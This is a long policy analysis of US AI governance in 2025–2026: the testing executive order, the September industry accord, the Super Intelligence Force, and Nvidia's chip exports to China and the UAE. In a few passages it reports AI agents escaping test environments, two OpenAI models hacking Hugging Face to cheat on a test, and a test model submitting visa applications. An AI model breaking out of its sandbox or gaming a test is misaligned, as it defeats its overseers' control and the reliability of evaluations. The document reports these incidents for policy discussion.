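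The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, differs from the leaked draft in two places, apart from minor wording changes.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger defences for government systems (section 2) | Most steps due within 30 days | Same |
| Classified test of hacking skills, with the NSA director deciding which models are covered (section 3a) | Included | Same |
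| Commerce Department's part in section 3 | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that director |
| Government access before release to trusted partners (section 3b) | Voluntary, up to 90 days | Voluntary, up to 30 days |
| Choice of trusted partners (section 3b) | Developer and government together | Same |
| Mandatory licensing (section 3c) | Not authorised | Same |
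| Prosecution of AI-assisted hacking (section 4) | A priority for the attorney general | Same |

A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the 30-day limit, the voluntary framework and the restriction to advanced models, and with pushing for the clause against licensing. But all of these except the 30-day limit were already in the May draft, so his call on 21 May did not add them. Sacks may have won those points earlier, or defended them in late May against officials who wanted compulsory testing.

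Commerce's role probably changed for a different reason. The department had been competing with the intelligence agencies for control of model testing, and the new wording gave its secretary, Howard Lutnick, a formal part.

Cutting the review period to 30 days matters less than it seems, because the 90 days in the May draft was a maximum. A company that offered 30 days would have complied fully. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* notes that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle, so perhaps few companies would have offered the full period. Still, companies can infer from the maximum how much time officials may want, and testers with a third of the time will probably find fewer flaws.

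Observers disagreed about who had won the dispute over the order. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, now works for the lobbying firm BGR. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). The think tank CSIS took the signed order as proof that opponents of regulation were still in charge (*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). Both readings are reasonable, because the order was already light-touch when Sacks objected to it.

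### Whether the call changed the policy

Sacks had access that no ordinary lobbyist has, and his call very probably caused the postponement. Trump's dislike of regulation made him easy to persuade, but it doesn't explain why he let his staff send invitations on Wednesday and then changed his mind on Thursday.

Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because chief executives could not come at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all planned to send someone less senior. The executives' absence could explain why Trump postponed a ceremony, but not why the review period became shorter.

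The call probably helped to shorten the period. Sacks and the industry had both asked for a shorter one before 21 May, but officials kept it at 90 days until Trump refused to sign. The final 30 days was a compromise between 90 and the 14 that companies had wanted, so it may owe as much to their lobbying as to Sacks.

There is much less evidence that a private interest motivated any of this. The shorter period applies to every developer and helps no company in which Sacks is known to have a stake. He had also made similar arguments against regulation for years.

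### Whether any ethics rule applied

By May, Sacks had left his post as White House AI adviser, but he was co-chair of PCAST, whose outside members are probably special government employees (SGEs). If he was one too, section 208 could have applied to his call, provided he was acting as an official and the order was a particular matter with a direct and predictable effect on something he owned.

It is uncertain whether he was acting as an official. He had taken part in the White House's review of the order that week, which suggests he was. But he called Trump on his own initiative, and the council had no known assignment on the order.

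Section 3 was probably a particular matter, because it targeted the few companies that develop frontier models. The financial effect would be hardest to prove, because a 90-day review of another company's model would have only a speculative effect on most of Craft's software companies. On the public facts, Sacks probably did not violate section 208, although his current holdings and any new waivers are not public.

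The rules also didn't bar him from passing on the industry's complaints, because an order covering all frontier developers has no specific parties. If he called as a private citizen, even fewer rules applied, but three senior officials had briefed him before the call, which is unusual for a private citizen.

Zuckerberg is also a member of the council, and his stake in Meta gives him a financial interest in rules for AI developers. But he could say that he made the call as Meta's chief executive, and section 208 does not stop a company's head from arguing for the company. Musk had no government post, so section 208 did not apply to him.

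### How the order has worked since

Sacks's fear of compulsory review came true within weeks. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company got approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

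Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by August, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really set up an involuntary licensing system. But the government acted against Anthropic under export law, which it could have used without the order, so refusing to sign would not have protected the companies from such action. An executive order also could not have created compulsory licensing on its own, because that requires authority from a statute, as Just Security explains.

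Amazon, which competes with Anthropic in developing AI models, had raised concerns with Bessent about the safety of Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). It is not clear whether Amazon's complaint led to the controls.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August. Three days later they presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, but they did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said the companies had not seen the details before the meeting.

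Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. It covers only closed models, which developers do not let others download. A covered model must also be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but neither term is clearly defined, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Limiting employees' access could matter for safety, because companies often use a new model internally long before they sell it.

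Neither the May draft nor the signed order had exempted downloadable models. The exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders by reducing the obstacles they face. But Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that some developers of such models fear customers will prefer closed ones that look "government-approved". There is no public evidence of who asked for the exemption.

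By 13 October, the White House had reached an accord with AI companies, but the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which appeared that day, lists what was still unknown about it. The leak of the May draft let outsiders check what Sacks's call had changed. Nobody outside the government and the companies it briefed can check the framework in the same way, although it determines whose models officials review and which partners get them early.

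## The White House accord of September 2026

The testing framework was about six weeks old when the heads of three competing AI companies called for a far more drastic measure, an AI slowdown. On 11 September 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals had to slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators internal access to Anthropic and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally coordinate on safety. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the promise, and Elon Musk agreed with them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

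AI companies had been reporting more and more incidents in which their agents got out of control. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. That month, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development.

Trump dismissed the executives' appeal two days after Amodei made it. He told reporters that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. Two of the competitors, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, had also played down the danger of runaway AI and had stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026).

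Both sides had money at stake. Huang sells chips to the whole industry, so a slowdown could reduce his sales no matter which company was ahead. A slowdown by every developer would have preserved the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI, while a slowdown by those two alone would have helped Meta and Musk's xAI catch up. But OpenAI backed the leaders' worry with action at its own expense, halting the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns.

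### What the companies promised

Trump and six executives signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House lunch on 29 September. The executives were Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft also had people at the lunch but declined to sign.

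The text is only 308 words long. YAC News' *The Real AI Threat Isn’t the Machines. It’s Money, Power and Impunity* (2026), a fiercely critical account, quotes much of it. Each company promised four things:

1. It will use internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and after release. The areas covered include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
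2. An internal team will make sure that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will review the reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

The first promise covers a gap in the June testing order, which applies to the last weeks before a model's release. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, so a company that checks a model only when the model is ready to sell can be too late.

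The accord named no auditor, set no deadlines or penalties, and did not require the companies to publish any results. An auditor might find that a company's controls do not detect when an agent connects to the internet without permission. The auditor would tell the board committee, which could insist on a repair or accept the chief executive's assurance that the problem is minor. Either way, the accord does not require anyone to tell the public or the company's competitors.

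Trump called the document "morally binding" when asked whether it was enforceable. He also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Those agencies can act against crimes, which don't include failing to hire an auditor.

The accord included the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed but not the slowdown. It made each company responsible for its own models, which is closer to the position of Huang and Zuckerberg. Companies that were already careful had little to change. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. Amodei told reporters after the lunch that how to address the risks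 was "still under discussion".

Trump's own opinions explain much of this result. He had rejected a slowdown before the lunch, and on the day of the signing he said he would "never stifle" the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who also attended, said consensus in Congress was elusive. A president who wanted to respond to public fear of AI without a new law had few options other than a voluntary agreement, whatever the companies advised.

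### Who wrote the terms

YAC News states that three of the signatories helped design the accord and are also building the body that would certify its auditors. No other report confirms that they helped design it, and the accord's similarity to Amodei's proposal does not show who drafted it, because his proposal was already public. Companies could plausibly have commented on a draft, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did with the testing order in May.

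The second half has better evidence. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with rivals on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and launch it by early 2027. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), Stan adds that, according to later reports, the body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. These details come from unnamed sources, and the plan could change.

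The companies took the idea from FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI companies' body would have no government oversight, and nobody has yet explained how it would enforce anything.

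According to The Information, the three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. This is evidence against the idea that the companies set out to avoid government oversight. Federal backing might also have served their interests, because it could have bound competitors that had not joined and protected the founding companies from antitrust suits.

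The accord leaves the most important choices to the companies, even if officials wrote every word of it. Each company picks its own auditor, and the companies set the standards together.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump first said that a committee of about 10 people might oversee the whole enterprise, and YAC News reports that he considered choosing its members from the industry. On 4 October he instead named four government officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". On the day of the accord, he had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

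Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Their task is to coordinate the government's work on AI and to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

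None of the four runs an AI company, which is an improvement on a committee of executives. But Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, and Michael led the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic while he owned shares in a competitor.

The Force has no budget and no authority from Congress. It adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). A State Department spokesman quoted there said the Force's first action followed an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. By 16 October the Force had told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

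The Force has no legal powers and can do little about a company that ignores that warning, but its leaders can act through their own agencies. Michael's department buys AI and had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation four days before Amodei signed the accord. Ferguson's agency can demand documents and sue. A company might therefore cooperate with the Force to stay on good terms with its leaders, even though the accord is voluntary.

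Ferguson's position is the most awkward. Before joining the Force, he opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped from their test environments. He was at the White House when the two companies signed the accord. Stan reported in early October that the companies could expect formal demands within weeks.

This is a clash between two public duties. It isn't a conflict of interest in the usual sense, which requires a private interest, but it could still distort both jobs. If Anthropic discovers that an agent has escaped, the Force wants a prompt and frank report, but Anthropic's lawyers will worry that the FTC could use it against the company. Ferguson might also treat the two companies leniently to preserve the accord. He could reduce the problem by letting somebody else handle either the investigation or the Force's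 dealings with those companies.

The investigation also affects competition, because Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the same promises but the FTC is not known to be investigating them over escaped agents. METR has the kind of experience that the accord's outside auditors will need, so a long investigation could make it harder for companies to find a good auditor.

### Federal testers and the White House

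The Commerce Department's testing centre, which by November had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), could check what the companies report about themselves. But it has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and its leadership has been unstable. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

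Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. According to the AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, Congress began asking why. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

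Reuters, relaying The Information, had earlier reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would work under science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

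Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. A White House official cited coordination problems as a reason for the move. Lutnick's invitation suggests that the White House did not simply seize the centre. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but without published reports outsiders would struggle to notice if someone did.

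Kratsios's role on PCAST adds to the concern. He would supervise the people who test Meta's and Google's models while co-chairing a council that includes Zuckerberg and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin.

### The case for letting companies police themselves

At the lunch, Vice President JD Vance told the executives to take the risks seriously and not to ask for "a regulatory regime that may make things worse", arguing that most bureaucrats know far less about AI than the people building it. Trump also said outsiders find it very hard to examine such complex models.

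Vance's argument is stronger on technical questions, such as how to detect an agent that hides what it is doing, than on how much risk the public should accept. The government is also partly responsible for its lack of expertise, and OpenAI itself has asked American policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

Musk had proposed a different kind of self-policing in July. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he told *The Economist*, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He wanted the leading companies to hold a safety call every few weeks and to give one another a week or two of early access to new models. Government would step in only if a company reported a problem that the developer was not fixing.

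The proposal has advantages. Suppose Birch, the invented company introduced earlier, receives Alder's new model ten days before its launch and finds that it can help a beginner break into a hospital's network. Birch's engineers have the expertise to find such dangers, and they have a reason to report them, because a delay would hurt Alder. But Birch could also exaggerate a small fault or copy what it learns about the model. And if Birch's own model has the same weakness, its executives may prefer to keep quiet about both.

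Peer review would also require companies to trust each other with valuable technology, and xAI has already accused OpenAI in court of stealing trade secrets. Musk said he would set aside his differences with Altman if they had to talk, but OpenAI's lawyers might want stronger assurances before giving xAI an unreleased model.

Trump described the accord in similar terms, telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the signed text requires only regular meetings and doesn't give any company the right to inspect a competitor's model. Four of the six signatories already exchanged information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so the meetings were not entirely new for them. Amazon and Microsoft also belong to the forum, but xAI was not a member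 when Musk made his proposal.

### Objections to the accord

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, argued that only regulation, legal liability and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. His point about the race applies to rival executives, because a company that spends an extra month on safety loses customers if its competitors don't wait, and the accord gives it no assurance that they will.

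Other experts, interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), thought the two companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. That may be true even if the executives are sincerely worried. A company that believes its product is dangerous has good reason to want safety rules and to prefer the ones it finds easiest to follow.

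Each company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who delivers bad news may lose a client. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai describes a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter requirements for auditors.

### Antitrust and joint standards

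If the three companies' Standards Authority certifies auditors, the job Desai asked about will go to companies that those auditors examine. This could also let the three companies influence the costs of competitors such as Meta and xAI, which were not among the founders named in September.

Amodei's request for a waiver shows that he took the legal problem seriously. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. OpenAI and Anthropic can each decide independently to slow down. But if they agree that neither will release a stronger model before June, their customers lose the benefit of competition between them, and a court could find the agreement illegal even if both companies acted out of concern for safety.

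Agreeing on a safety standard is usually less risky than agreeing on a release date, but companies can misuse standards too. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a letter sent in an engineering society's name that implied a small company's boiler safety device was dangerous. An executive of the company's main competitor sat on the society's boiler committee and had helped arrange the letter. The court held the society liable, even though the society had not known about the scheme.

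A rule for AI could do similar damage even if nobody schemed to cause it. Suppose the Standards Authority requires developers to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. There are good safety reasons for the rule, and a company that keeps its models on its own servers can comply easily. A company that lets customers download its models can't, because it can't recall the copies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from models on their own servers, so the rule would cost them much less than it would cost a company that relied on downloads.

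A broad waiver would protect honest cooperation on safety, but it would also make this kind of rule harder to challenge. A narrower waiver could let companies share information about dangerous behaviour while still forbidding them to agree on prices or customers. It could also require a public agency to approve joint standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules. Ferguson would have a say in how strictly the government treats such cooperation, because the FTC enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department.

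### The first deadlines

The Force and the six signatories met on 3 December and agreed on deadlines for the promises. The companies therefore helped decide the timetable, whoever wrote the September text. The White House published the deadlines that evening. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as calling the promises part of a "nonbinding accord".

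| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for independent board members to meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

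The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta or xAI has an auditor. But the promises are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and release several new models before the first audit is complete. The wording for the board committee is weaker still, because a company only has to "aim" to hold the meeting.

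By 6 December the Force had a charter, an instruction to report incidents and this timetable, and the first deadline was more than three weeks away. The Standards Authority may not open until early 2027. If it certifies auditors, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could set the test for auditors they have already hired.

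## Chip exports, Gulf deals and international agreements

The September accord covered only American companies. Chip exports and safety agreements also depend on what China, the Gulf states and other governments want, so an executive's influence is harder to distinguish from ordinary diplomacy. The best evidence concerns Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified under oath in December 2026 that he had bargained with Trump over the terms of its sales to China.

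### Two reversals on Nvidia's chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China, to slow the country's progress on advanced AI, including military AI. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits. Nvidia's H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance by the measure in the export rules, though its newer Blackwell chips are faster than the H200.

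| Date | US policy on chips for China | Huang and the government |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocks H20 sales | Huang lobbies against the block for months |
| July 2025 | Agrees to license H20 sales again | Meets Trump on 10 July, four days before Nvidia announces the reversal |
| August 2025 | Takes 15 percent of the revenue from the licensed sales | Negotiates the share with Trump |
| December 2025 | Allows H200 sales to approved customers for a 25 percent cut | Meets Trump on 3 December, five days before the announcement |
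| January 2026 | Reviews H200 licences case by case instead of presuming denial | |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Resigns as chief executive and returns 11 days later with Trump's help |

The block on H20 exports put $5.5 billion at stake for Nvidia, according to Kurtenbach's *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (2025). Huang campaigned against the block by meeting Trump in the Oval Office, building relationships with White House officials and attending a $1 million-a-seat dinner for a chance to speak with the president, according to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*.

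Neither side has said what the two men discussed on 10 July (The Next Platform, *The Art Of The GPU Deal*, 2025). Huang played down his part in the reversal (AP News, *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*, 2025). The administration was also negotiating with Beijing at the time, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of a trade agreement under which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets. The trade talks could explain the timing of the reversal just as well as the meeting.

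In August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent of the H20 revenue and that Huang had talked him down to 15. Huang testified that in the H200 negotiation Trump first wanted 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25, which Huang accepted (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On sales of that size, the difference between 50 and 25 percent is $600 million.

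Huang's access therefore probably influenced a term of the deal. It is less clear that he changed the policy, because Trump was already willing to sell when he named a price, and the testimony doesn't show why. Trump also knew that Huang was bargaining for Nvidia, so he was unlikely to mistake Huang for a neutral adviser.

No ethics rule restricted Huang, because he joined the president's science council only in March 2026, after Trump had made both decisions.

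The fee gives the government a quarter of the proceeds, and so its own reason to approve sales. The officials who grant the licences don't receive the money, so they have no private interest in it, but it could still make them less strict. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected to the 15 percent deal, saying export controls "aren't bargaining chips".

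### The ballroom and the deleted messages

Lawmakers also asked Huang about Nvidia's $25 million gift towards Trump's new ballroom. Someone at the White House requested the money in October 2025, while Nvidia was waiting for a decision on its more advanced chips. The company paid and asked not to be named, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). Huang testified that he did not know who had made the request, but that it was not Trump or, to his knowledge, Lutnick.

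Two months later Trump approved the H200 sales. The timing looks bad, but there is no public evidence that the gift bought the decision. The White House's list of ballroom donors included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which were not seeking permission to sell H200s to China but had plenty of other business with the government.

Some of the evidence may no longer exist. Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (2026) that Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. Huang said he had spoken with Trump a handful of times over a year, usually by phone and alone. He also said he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump or Lutnick.

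### Whether selling the chips is good policy

Huang argues that an export ban removes American companies from a critical market and helps their Chinese competitors. Chinese customers buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei can use the revenue to develop better chips and sell them to other countries. Huang estimates that the market Nvidia has left is worth about $100 billion a year. He also told the lawmakers that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

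The argument against selling advanced chips to China is that computing power is one of the main things Chinese laboratories lack. Better chips would let them train stronger models, which the Chinese military could use. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million the companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). About a quarter of the approved chips were for Alibaba and Tencent, based on figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies.

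Huang is a poor adviser on this question by his own account. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he testified that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips, was unfamiliar with their military uses, and would defer to the government on such matters. The committee's Republican leaders are hostile to him, and their summary is selective. If it is accurate on this point, however, Huang could tell the president how a ban would affect Nvidia's sales, but not how much those sales would help China's military.

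China has complicated both arguments by turning the chips away. By January 2026 David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the licence records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If he is right, American exports will do less than Huang hopes to keep Chinese developers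 dependent on Nvidia, and they will also help the Chinese military less than his critics fear.

AMD's Lisa Su competes with Huang but was unlikely to correct him, because the same decisions reopened China to AMD. AMD had earned 24 percent of its 2024 revenue there, compared with 13 percent for Nvidia.

### Sacks and the Senate's chip restriction

American companies that buy chips had more reason to disagree with Huang. In September 2025 the Senate was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers a right of first refusal on advanced chips bound for export. Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, urged senators to remove it from the annual defence bill, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*. The administration argued that the requirement would burden foreign buyers and drive them towards Chinese suppliers.

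That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business supported the restriction, which would have helped them get Nvidia's chips ahead of foreign customers. Lawmakers therefore heard from large American companies with money at stake on both sides. Congress left the provision out of the final bill in December.

Sacks's lobbying is well documented, but it is hard to connect to his investments. The hundreds of software companies in his firm's portfolio had little to gain from Nvidia's sales in China, and might have benefited if American buyers had been given priority. The senators got part of what they wanted from the Commerce Department. Its January 2026 rule requires exporters to show, among other conditions, that H200 sales to China will not reduce the chip production available to American customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce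 Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

### The rule of November 2026

The January rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the government still refuses permission by default to ship the same chips to China from a third country.

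Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as roughly the performance of 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

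The investment bank Jefferies forecast that these restrictions could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, which is strong evidence that Huang does not control export policy. But he may have helped to delay them. Axios reports, citing unnamed sources, that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales three times and that Lutnick stalled them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 licences faster.

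Trump said Lutnick may have delayed the rule to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The government issued the rule only days after Huang resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang's absence may have made it easier to issue the rule, but the scandal had also made inaction difficult to defend in Congress.

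On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. Six days later its board reinstated Huang, saying that input from the US government had left it confident he posed no security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). The White House said Trump had been "totally involved". People mostly worry that presidents will depend on the executives who advise them, but Huang now also depends on the president, which gives him a reason to avoid giving unwelcome advice.

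### The Emirati data centres

During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for an AI campus that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. A week later, OpenAI, the Emirati AI company G42 and several American suppliers announced the first part, a one-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

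Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, also chairs G42 and MGX, an investment company with stakes in both OpenAI and xAI. These roles are public knowledge. As security adviser he is responsible for any promise to keep the chips away from China, but he also gains as chairman when more chips arrive. American ethics law does not apply to him, and his own government may see no conflict, because the ruling family directs much of the economy. American negotiators still had to judge his assurances knowing that his companies would profit if they accepted them.

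Sacks publicly defended the deal, arguing that the servers are too large to smuggle easily and that inspectors could count them. Most of what the public knows about his part in the negotiations comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times described him in September 2025 as a central figure in the talks. Mintz also mentions scrutiny inside the government over the risk that China would get the chips. *How Nvidia beat the AI chip ban*, in the newsletter AI Exec, summarises an earlier Times report in which Sacks and Huang cited the Emirati deal as a reason to make American chips a global standard, like the dollar. If that is right, the Emirati deal helped to loosen the rules for another country.

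The president's family had a more obvious private interest in good relations with Tahnoon than Sacks did. MGX used a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto company, World Liberty Financial, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. The Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered the chips in return. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, partly from company documents, that just before Trump's inauguration an investment firm backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty.

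The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025, citing only unnamed sources, that Musk was angry to learn that Sam Altman's OpenAI was about to get the deal. He reportedly told G42 officials on a call that Trump would not approve their plan unless it included xAI. White House officials reviewed the terms after he complained, then went ahead without xAI.

If the account is accurate, Musk tried to use his access to the president to get his company, xAI, into a competitor's project. He was still a special government employee (SGE), and the project had named parties, so section 208 could have applied if he intervened as an official. Telling a foreign company what the president would approve may also have broken the rule against using public office for private gain. The attempt failed. Trump reportedly wanted to announce the deal before he left the Gulf, and adding xAI would have meant reopening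 a finished agreement between two governments.

### Promises made in Seoul

Safety agreements offer executives less immediate profit than chip deals, but their wording can favour some companies over others. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to state the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

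Each company could set its own limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks of this kind, so the commitments required more work from competitors such as Meta and xAI. But the extra work was small, as with California's SB 53, and both companies signed. The British and South Korean governments had their own reason to build on existing practice, because it made agreement easier.

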